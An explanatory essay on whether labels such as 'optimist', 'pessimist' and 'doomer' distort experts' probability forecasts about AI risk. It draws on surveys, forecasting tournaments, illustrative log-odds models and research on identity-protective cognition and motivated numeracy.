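# Do the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" distort experts' AI forecasts?

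## Expert AI forecasts and the names given to forecasters

In an expert AI forecast, someone who knows the field or has a record of good predictions judges how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how much good or harm it will do. The expert usually gives a probability, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, or a year by which AI will have some ability. People rely on these judgments because the events have no precedents from which to calculate a rate.

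The experts disagree widely, and people in the debate call them optimists or pessimists, skeptics or concerned, "doomers" or "accelerationists". These camp labels, which group forecasters by outlook, are convenient, but they may also affect the forecasts. An expert known as a doomer might feel strange giving a forecast of 2%, as might an expert known as an optimist giving 30%. If so, part of the disagreement between camps would come from the labels rather than from what the experts believe about AI.

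### Ways of collecting a forecast

Elicitation is the process of getting a person to state a belief as a number. The simplest form is a survey in which researchers ask many people the same questions once. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents could type in any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted that question for the audience of a Harvard event. Audience members chose from ranges and were told to assume that AI development goes ahead largely unimpeded, so the same person could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

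The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and develops forecasting methods, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month since June 2025. The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can track how each person's forecasts change. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to the same question about AI's impact on society, nine months apart. In principle, researchers could also use a panel to see whether people's forecasts change after they are labelled optimists or pessimists.

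In a tournament, forecasters compete or collaborate under set rules, often with prizes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some of them specialists in particular risks and the rest superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants explained their probabilities to one another over four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments. This is much more social than filling in a form, because people learn who holds which view and others see them revise their own.

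Some people simply announce their "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The term began as shorthand in online discussion and spread in 2023, when well-known researchers started to warn of the danger in public. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list figures from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They caution that these numbers follow no standard method, that many come without a time frame, and that speakers use "doom" to mean different outcomes.

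Such figures can also change meaning when others cite them. In September 2025 the news site Axios quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as seeing a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". A year later the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) linked to that article and gave the 25% as Amodei's estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although the words Axios quoted could also describe disasters that humanity survives.

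A p(doom) is also attributed to a named person, unlike an answer in a survey's pooled results. Some critics see quoting one as a way to signal membership in the circle of people who take AI risk seriously, which would make the number itself partly a label.

### Why nobody can score a forecast for 2100

Forecasters normally measure their accuracy with a scoring rule, which Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines in its *Scores FAQ* as a function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. A common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 20%. They score 0.0025 and 0.04 if there is no catastrophe, and 0.9025 and 0.64 if there is one. These forecasts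 can't be scored until a catastrophe happens or the century ends, and if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to score them. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would also do little to show which expert was the better forecaster, since both thought that outcome more likely.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets handle distant questions poorly, because a bet ties up the bettor's capital until the question resolves.

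An obvious substitute is to trust the forecasters who were most accurate on near-term questions about the distant future too. The organisers of the 2022 tournament plan to test this by comparing accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 as the answers come in, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. So far 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes, and the next batch comes due in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on those 38 and participants' views on long-term risks, so that accuracy gives little help in choosing between low and high risk estimates for 2100.

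Another substitute is to let people vote on the outcome. In one question, the expert panelists estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means roughly AI that can do nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals. A vote gives the question an answer that somebody can look up, but that answer is the opinion of the same people whose opinions are under study.

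AI forecasters do not remove the problem either, because an AI system's probability for 2100, like a person's, cannot be checked until the outcome is known. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

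A forecaster who adjusts a forecast about next year to please friends will soon look foolish. That risk is smaller on distant questions, and Karger and colleagues cite this when they try to explain why months of argument in the tournament changed so few minds. If labels can shift forecasts at all, they are likely to do so on questions about 2100.

### How a label attaches

Some people choose their own labels. Supporters of rapid AI development have put "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, beside their names on social media, and some people who expect disaster call themselves doomers. People who adopt such labels tell their audience what kind of forecast to expect.

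Other people are given a label by someone else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes online debate about AI risk as turning tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Journalists also label people, though usually with less malice. In 2024 *The New Yorker* ran an article headlined "Among the A.I. Doomsayers". People may accept the label or resent it, and someone who resents being called a doomer might even give a lower estimate of the risk to escape the name.

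Researchers also label forecasters, often after collecting their answers. The simplest method is to set cut-offs, counting everyone above one probability as concerned and everyone below another as a skeptic. A more elaborate method uses statistics to find answers that go together. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, looked at which beliefs correlated, and named two worldviews, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look for "schools of thought" in its panel in a similar way, by clustering people's forecasts. Researchers can also tell people their camp beforehand, as when the institute recruited skeptical and concerned groups for a joint project in 2023.

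Field named the worldviews after the respondents had finished the questionnaire, so the names cannot have influenced their answers. But a label that someone has been publicly known by for years might influence every forecast they give.

### Two distinctions

A person's held belief is the probability they would act on in private, for example when deciding whether to change careers. Their stated probability is the number they give when asked. The two can differ for reasons unrelated to camps. In a contest with a single prize, even the best forecaster can sometimes raise their chance of winning by reporting a more moderate number than they believe. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) raise a related worry that when forecasters are paid to predict one another's answers, a forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic has a reason to report something other than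 their true belief.

It is sometimes unclear which estimate represents an expert's view. In a 2024 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but he put it at 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Both answers are honest, but a reporter who prints only one makes Hinton sound like a member of one camp or the other.

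The other distinction is between label effects and selection effects, either of which can produce a gap between camps. A label effect is a change in an expert's stated probability that the label itself causes. The label might change only what the expert says, or it might in time also change what the expert believes, for instance through identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group. A selection effect is a difference between camps that exists because somebody sorted people by the forecasts they already held.

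Selection alone can produce a large gap between labeled groups. For example, 200 experts might each write down a probability of catastrophe, alone and anonymously, without having heard of any camps. If a researcher then calls everyone above 10% "concerned" and everyone below 1% "skeptical", and excludes the rest, the cut-offs guarantee that the two groups' averages differ by more than a factor of ten. The labels had no effect on the forecasts, because the experts gave their probabilities before the labels existed.

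Labels used in everyday debate, such as "doomer", also follow from forecasts, though less neatly. The people who adopt the word already expect disaster, and critics apply it to people whose high estimates of the risk they have heard. The label may then push later forecasts further in the same direction, but comparing the two camps cannot separate that effect from the difference that already existed.

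### A small model

Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing small probabilities. A move from 0.5% to 1% doubles the risk, while a move from 50% to 50.5% barely changes it, yet both are half a percentage point. The usual remedy is log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), also called the logit. On this scale, the first move is about 0.70 and the second about 0.02. Log odds are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, so an analyst has to replace an answer like Andreessen's with some very small number.

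The following model is an illustration only. It comes from no published study, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a labelled expert states a compromise between the held belief and the number that people expect from the expert's camp:

logit(stated) = (1 − w) · logit(held) + w · logit(number expected of the camp)

"Held" means the belief the expert would have without the label, and w is the weight of the label. The expert reports the held belief when w is 0 and the camp's number when w is 1.

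Suppose two experts both hold 5%, and w is 0.3. One is known as a pessimist, and people expect pessimists to say 20%. The other is known as an optimist, and people expect optimists to say 0.5%. The log odds of 5%, 20% and 0.5% are about −2.94, −1.39 and −5.29. For the pessimist, the formula gives 0.7 × (−2.94) + 0.3 × (−1.39), or about −2.48, which converts to 7.7%. For the optimist, it gives about −3.65, or 2.5%. The two experts would therefore appear to differ by a factor of three, even though they agree completely.

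Real camps disagree to begin with, so in the model the label accounts for less of the gap between their forecasts. Suppose the typical pessimist believes 10% and the typical optimist 1%, with everything else unchanged. They then state about 12.4% and 0.8%. Measured in log odds, the label accounts for roughly a sixth of the gap between these stated forecasts, and the rest comes from their prior disagreement. An outsider who sees only the stated forecasts cannot distinguish this case from one in which w is zero and the two experts believe exactly what they state.

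The gap between the camps can stay the same even when the label effect is strong. If people expect each camp to say what its average member already believes (averaged in log odds), the formula leaves the camps' averages unchanged for any value of w. The spread inside each camp shrinks, because members move towards their own camp's average. A label therefore widens the gap only if the public image of a camp is more extreme than its members are.

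To show that w is zero, an experimenter would have to assign the labels at random. The experimenter could tell a random half of a group of experts that they belong with the pessimists and the other half that they belong with the optimists, then ask everyone for a probability. The two halves should hold about the same beliefs on average, so any difference in the average log odds they state must come from the label. If the expected numbers are 20% for pessimists and 0.5% for optimists, that difference should equal w × 3.91, or about 1.17 when w = 0.3. If the experimenter finds no difference, with a margin of error of 0.2 either way, w lies within about 0.05 of zero.

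The experts would have to notice the label, believe it, and have some idea of what each camp is supposed to say. Otherwise a null result would mean only that the treatment failed. Opposite reactions could also cancel out. An expert who resents being called a "pessimist" and lowers their estimate has a negative w, and enough of these experts would offset the ones who moved toward their label.

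## What the words optimist and pessimist leave out

Even if an experimenter ran that study and found that w is zero, meaning that labels never change the number an expert states, labels could still mislead people who hear about the experts. Someone who reads that a researcher is an "optimist" has to guess what the researcher predicts, because the word fits very different predictions.

### Four questions in one word

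Calling someone an optimist about AI can mean that they expect fast progress, think a disaster is unlikely, or expect the good effects to outweigh the bad. The word also leaves out the time frame, and a person can be confident about the next ten years but worried about the rest of the century.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is an optimist about AI's dangers and something of a pessimist about its progress. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which analyses how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argue about AI, counts him as an optimist about existential risk. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a report on AI and jobs, lists him among the people who doubt that current methods will be enough and think further breakthroughs need fundamentally new ideas. The two views fit together well, since slow progress would leave more time to make AI safe.

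In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts imply that a deadly global catastrophe is five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters wrote that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of the world's population, the study's threshold. Some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules first, so they could expect serious accidents and still give a low probability.

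How a question defines the outcome and what period it covers matter just as much. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single hurricane can cost that much, so the result is less pessimistic than it sounds. An expert could give 15% on the study's question and 0.1% for human extinction by 2100 without contradiction.

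### Optimists who give disaster a real chance

The largest body of evidence on this is the 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. About 15% of the people contacted responded, according to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published by AI Impacts.

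One question told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity:

- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

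Of the 2,704 people who answered, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and Grace and colleagues call them net optimists. Yet 48% of net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

More than half of the researchers who saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, were net optimists. In the whole sample, 58% gave such outcomes at least 5%, including the roughly 33% who were also net optimists (0.68 × 0.48).

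The exact figures are uncertain. People with little practice in using probabilities may write 5% when they mean a much smaller chance, a concern that AI Impacts discusses. If many respondents did this, fewer than 48% of net optimists take extinction seriously. People who fear AI may also have been keener to take part. However, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, on separate questions about extinction.

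Calling researchers "worried" is no more precise than calling them "pessimists" unless one adds what the worry is about. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports, "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. In that survey, 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

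Grace ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts described its results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). This policy view doesn't reveal their forecasts, because a researcher might want a slowdown either because disaster seems likely or because even a 2% chance of extinction seems far too high.

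The same goes for *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. It describes a possible "dramatically better future" and, in the same paragraph, a real risk that AI will advance beyond our ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Selective quotation could easily make them look like either optimists or doomers.

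### What a cut-off throws away

Researchers who use probabilities to sort experts into camps have to choose a cutoff, and experts just either side of it can have almost identical forecasts. The four experts below are invented. Each divides 100% among the outcomes in Grace's question, and the last column labels them by comparing their probabilities for the two good outcomes and the two bad ones.

| Expert | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Label |
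|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 26% | 9% | 35% | 10% | Net optimist |
| Ben | 20% | 25% | 9% | 36% | 10% | Net pessimist |
| Chloe | 50% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% | Net optimist |
| Dev | 5% | 30% | 25% | 39% | 1% | Net pessimist |

Ana would have to move only one percentage point, from "on balance good" to "on balance bad", to match Ben exactly, but 40 points to match Chloe. Yet Ana and Chloe are both "optimists" and Ben is a "pessimist". The labels are even more misleading for a reader who cares mainly about extinction, because Chloe, an optimist, gives extremely bad outcomes 20 times the probability that Dev, a pessimist, does.

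Cut-offs also distort changes over time. Suppose everyone at 10% or above counts as "concerned". An expert who moves from 9% to 11% seems to have switched sides, while one who moves from 11% to 60% seems not to have moved. In log odds, the first change is about 0.22 and the second about 2.50, more than ten times as large.

This happens with real data too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. A reporter would have found falling concern by counting the "concerned", but no change by looking at the median. Within the 2023 survey alone, lowering the cut-off from 10% to 5% turns the concerned from a minority (38%) into a majority (58%).

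To estimate how much information the labels lose, suppose that experts' forecasts, measured in log odds, follow a bell curve and that a cut-off at the middle divides them into optimists and pessimists. The correlation between forecast and label is then √(2/π), or about 0.80. Squaring it shows that the label accounts for about 64% of the variation in forecasts. The other 36% consists of differences among people with the same label. A label that covers only the most extreme tenth of experts at one end of the range accounts for about 34%. These figures are rough, because real forecasts bunch at round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%. They are also a best case, because they assume that everyone applies the label at the same point.

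### The quarrel over "doomer"

People disagree about how likely someone must think doom is to count as a "doomer". In 2023, users of online forums about AI risk argued over whether to stop using the word. One critic had taken it to mean someone who puts the chance of doom above roughly 80%, then asked a few people at a party and found that they understood it differently.

A few party guests are not a representative sample, but the difference in thresholds could greatly change how many people count as doomers. If a doomer is anyone who gives at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey were doomers. If the threshold is 80%, at most about 12% could have been, because the average answer was 9%.

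The critics' main objection was that "doomer" turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "Given the evidence I have, I think disaster is likely" can revise that view next week, but for someone who says "I'm a doomer", revising it can feel like leaving a group. The label also creates an opposing group of non-doomers, and each side starts to defend its own members. The word's similarity to "boomer", which people also use as an insult, makes this worse. The critics preferred explicit descriptions, such as "people who put the chance of doom above 80%". They thought the extra length might be an advantage, since it makes talking about people slightly harder and so encourages talking about arguments.

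Some users replied that the word refers to a real cluster of beliefs, only one of which is that disaster has a high probability, and that people need a short name for it. "AI pessimist" would be a poor replacement because it also fits people who dislike AI for other reasons. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, is scathing about both AI products and predictions of doom. "AI safety" already covers people with quite different aims. Others replied that a new word would change very little because social media makes debates tribal by rewarding people for sharing posts with followers who already agree.

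Words that mark people as members of a group can be useful, and the reply about clusters is a good reason to want a short name. But a name for a cluster of beliefs only helps if people agree on which beliefs belong to it, so the complaint about ambiguity remains. The reply about social media is harder to judge. If it is right, any polite substitute for "doomer" should soon become an insult too. We would need experiments, rather than an argument among forum users, to find out whether the word itself changes how anyone thinks.

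### Finer vocabularies

One alternative is to use more camps, with clearer definitions. Tawil sorts views about AI and jobs into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect AI to change work gradually, over several decades or longer. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Tawil finds two disputes behind these camps. One is over how quickly AI will improve and firms will adopt it, and the other is over how strong and how fast job creation will be.

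This grouping is clearer than "optimist" and "pessimist" because it specifies what is expected to happen and, for two of the camps, roughly when. But someone who expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys over the next 40 years is both "patient" and "excited", because the first label describes the speed of change and the second its direction. Tawil acknowledges that the camps are not mutually exclusive and that one after another could turn out to be right.

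Views also differ widely within each camp. The excited include "market optimists" such as Marc Andreessen, who has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". They also include "conditional optimists" such as the economist David Autor, who argues that AI could restore middle-skill jobs if people use it well. Autor describes this as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible", so it is inaccurate to count him among the people predicting a jobs boom.

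Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gets opposite labels on the same topic. Tawil puts him among the alarmed, while Koçak and colleagues class his view of jobs as optimistic, based on a podcast interview. He may have changed his position since that interview. But both labels could be right, because someone can expect enormous disruption and still think it will be worth it. In the interview, Altman expected AI to eliminate many jobs, but also to create new ones and make society richer.

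In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues try to break each opinion into the premises behind it. An earlier version of the paper compared "doomer" and "boomer" perspectives, where a boomer is an enthusiast for AI. The current version labels each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, so one person can appear on both sides. In 40 of the possible pairings of an optimistic with a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, both conclusions came from the same speaker, sometimes in different episodes.

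The researchers used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their supporting premises from podcast episodes released between 2018 and 2026, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and judged whether one person could consistently hold both. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about AI's effects on human relationships. On those last two topics, calling one speaker an optimist and another a pessimist usually doesn't mean that their conclusions conflict.

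The analysis also suggests that about 40% of the underlying disagreements between the existential-risk camps concern causes and 26% concern forecasts, while only 11% concern values. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Much of the disagreement is about how the technology will behave, but "optimist" and "pessimist" make it sound like a difference in temperament.

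Guests on one podcast are not a cross-section of experts, and the results depend on the judgment of language models, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and neither had reservations about 196 of them. For forecasting, a bigger limitation is that the method doesn't recover probabilities. LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable is consistent with either a 0.01% or a 3% chance of extinction, and even a detailed list of premises won't show which.

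## Identity-protective cognition and its disputed evidence

A label can mislead an audience, and belonging to a camp could also change a person's own judgment. The best-known theory of how this could happen is identity-protective cognition. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School proposed it to explain why Americans stay divided over questions of fact, such as whether gun control reduces crime, when good evidence is easy to find.

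### How a belief becomes a badge

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) set out the theory in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. It applies when opinions on a question of fact become a sign of group membership. For example, once most people in one group think the climate is warming dangerously and most people in a rival group don't, anyone who gives an opinion on the climate also reveals which group they belong to.

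Being wrong about such a question does an ordinary citizen almost no harm, because one person's opinion won't change the climate or the law. But people who disagree with their own group can lose a great deal, including friends' trust, standing in the community and sometimes work. Individuals are therefore better off believing what their group believes, and they come to read evidence in a way that lets them keep believing it. Kahan and colleagues think this is rational for each person but disastrous for a democracy, because its citizens then can't agree on the facts.

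This argument depends on the punishment that people expect, which may be more than they would receive. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, cite research in which American partisans predicted far more backlash from their own side for voicing dissent than they received. On average, they overestimated it by about 0.87 standard deviations.

Identity-protective cognition is a theory about what people believe, so it doesn't cover someone who privately thinks the group is wrong but keeps quiet out of tact or timidity.

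Kahan and colleagues also stress that the process is rare. Americans could divide into camps over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether phone radiation is dangerous, but they don't. Very few facts become markers of group identity, and on all the others, people with more scientific understanding generally use it to get closer to the truth.

### What the theory predicts for AI forecasters

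A researcher widely known as a doomer might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, close to the numbers most of their friends and colleagues give. Suppose a new paper reports that advanced AI systems are easier to supervise than people feared. Colleagues will notice at once if the researcher drops to 10%, but nobody can show before 2100 that 30% was too high. According to Kahan's theory, the researcher will look hard for flaws in the paper, find some because most papers have them, and end up at 28%. An optimist would accept the same paper after a quick read, but would look hard for flaws in a paper with alarming results.

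If the theory of identity-protective cognition is right, optimists and pessimists should interpret the same evidence differently on questions that have come to signal which camp someone belongs to, such as the probability of doom, but not on other questions, such as next year's chip prices. Making answers anonymous shouldn't reduce the distortion much, because the researcher sincerely believes the 28% estimate.

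A label assigned by a stranger should have little effect, because people lose no standing by leaving a group they joined an hour ago. An experiment that assigns labels at random could therefore show no effect, even if being known as a doomer for years changes how a person reads evidence.

Kahan and colleagues predicted that people who are good with numbers would disagree more on badge questions, because they are better equipped to find support for what their group believes. The usual view is that people disagree about science because they don't understand it well enough, which implies that better reasoners should disagree less. If the prediction holds for AI forecasting, the people with the most technical skill would also be the best at defending their camp.

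### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

To test this prediction, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults the results of a made-up experiment and asked what it showed. In one version, researchers had tested a new skin cream on people with rashes. Yu and Opfer (2024), who reused the problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

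| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Of the 298 users, 223 improved (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (84%). The cream seems to work at a glance because 223 is much the largest number in the table. The experimenters chose the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts, comparing only along the top row or only down the first column, lead to the wrong answer.

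A second version swapped the column headings, so that the numbers showed the cream working. Two more versions used the same numbers for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime falling or rising instead of the rash getting better or worse. Each participant saw one of the four versions. The experimenters also used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They determined each person's politics from party and ideology.

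Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, numeracy helped and politics made no difference, though only people in the top tenth for numeracy reached 75% correct. In the gun versions, that group reached only 57%.

People's answers about guns depended heavily on their politics. Kahan and colleagues found that partisans were more likely to read the table correctly if the correct answer supported their side's view than if it contradicted it. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who had solved three of the numeracy problems and 45 points among those who had solved seven.

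Most of the extra gap came from numerate people doing better when the correct answer was welcome. When the data showed that the ban had increased crime, numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to recognize this than less numerate conservatives. When the data showed a decrease, numerate liberals were 32 points more likely to recognize it than less numerate liberals. When the correct answer was unwelcome, numeracy added only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

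Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people stop thinking. The quick reading of the table is always wrong. People who like the answer it gives accept it, however good they are with numbers. People who dislike it keep working, but only the numerate ones find the right answer. They called this "motivated numeracy".

The effect later became famous, but the estimate of it was very uncertain. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the data fit an effect anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

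### What happened when others tried it

Later studies mostly found that people read such tables in their own side's favour, but few found that numerate people do it more. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning overall but did not find more of it among numerate people. When participants considered competing interpretations of the data before answering, highly numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs.

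In 2021, Persson and colleagues ran a pre-registered replication with 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for political differences to grow with numeracy. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted one independent reproduction of the numeracy effect (in Australia), six papers reporting failures to reproduce it, and three reporting mixed results, including Persson's.

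Kahan and Ellen Peters reasonably argued that many of the early failed replications used small samples of whoever was available, and that the effect might only appear in a large sample of typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough. They kept Kahan's numbers and used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

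People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the political effect was actually larger among less numerate people. It was 19 points among those with below-median numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although this difference could easily be chance.

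Even the simpler claim, that people read tables in their side's favour, doesn't always hold. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) applied the method to masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine with 1,114 participants. Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically. These were among the new factual questions most likely to have become badges of political identity in America by then, so the result is a problem for Kahan's theory. In contrast, *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that people did judge fictitious climate studies according to their attitudes. More numerate participants were better at telling the studies apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed the bias towards their own side.

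The numeracy effect is probably very small or absent, which removes the specific reason to fear that skilled AI forecasters are the most biased. But the best American sample still shows a general effect of about 9 points at every level of numeracy, so there is no sign that being good with numbers protects against this bias.

### Divergence without a motive

The 9 points might have nothing to do with loyalty. Liberals and conservatives already hold different beliefs about guns, and people with different beliefs can properly respond to the same information differently. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this objection to Kahan's interpretation. As Stagnaro and colleagues summarise it, the numerate participants may have been deferring to what they believed before they saw the table, not to their political identities.

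A short calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a study of a handgun ban will find less crime, and knows from experience that their quick reading of a table is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the quick reading is right depends on what it says:

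- "Less crime": (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%
- "More crime": (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 37%

A sensible person with limited time would accept an answer they expected and recheck one that surprised them. Only numerate people would benefit much from rechecking, so a group of people who did this would produce Kahan's original pattern even if none of them cared about their standing with other liberals.

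Kahan's own data contain a hint of this. Participants did better on average at the gun problem when the correct answer was that the ban had increased crime, after allowing for their politics and numeracy. The difference was 26 points for a person with average politics and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, and suggested as an explanation that many people on both sides already expected the ban not to work.

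The same problem affects AI forecasts. Suppose a pessimist gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and an optimist gives 1%. Both read a report whose findings are three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule tells each of them to multiply their odds by three:

- Pessimist: odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability from 20% to 43%
- Optimist: odds go from 0.0101 to 0.0303, and the probability from 1% to 2.9%

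Both experts responded perfectly to the evidence. Each moved up by 1.10 in log odds, so the gap between them stayed at 3.21 on that scale. In percentage points the gap grew from 19 to 40, and a journalist might well write, wrongly, that the report had polarised the field.

People who start with the same forecast can come to disagree because they trust a source differently. Suppose two experts, whose only motive is to be right, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A research group that works on AI dangers then announces an alarming result. The first expert thinks the group would announce such a result 80% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 20% of the time if not, so the announcement multiplies the odds by four and raises this expert's forecast to 31%. The second thinks the group usually finds something alarming either way, 80% of the time if a catastrophe were coming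 and 70% if not, so this expert multiplies the odds by only 1.14 and goes to 11%.

A motive can be impossible to tell apart from a prior belief. Hyland and Albarracin model belief change as a trade-off between the benefits of holding a belief, including social ones, and the cost of moving away from what one believed before. For a question with two possible answers, the simplest model of this kind gives

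logit(new belief) = logit(earlier belief) + ln(strength of the evidence) + m

The strength of the evidence is the multiplier from the examples above, and m is how much the person gains from believing in the catastrophe. After any single piece of evidence, an expert who honestly starts at 10% but has a motive of m = 0.81 reaches the same number as an expert who starts at 20% and has no motive. Someone who sees only their final forecasts cannot tell which expert has the motive.

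Identity-protective motives and different starting points have different effects over time if the motives act again on each new piece of evidence. If two experts differ only in their starting points, the gap between their forecasts in log odds stays the same however many reports they both read. If pessimists add 0.2 to every update and optimists subtract 0.2, five reports widen the gap by 2.0. Researchers could look for this widening by surveying the same experts every month, but they would need reports from sources that both camps trust equally, because unequal trust also widens the gap.

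### Attempts to isolate the motive

Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they believed beforehand and adjusted for it, and the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had their own effect of about 6 points. This is the best evidence that people do more than apply what they already believed, though it isn't conclusive. A brief question about someone's position is a crude measure of everything they believe about guns, so part of the remaining 8 points could still be prior belief. The adjustment could also remove too much, if people formed their prior beliefs through years of interpreting evidence to favor their political side.

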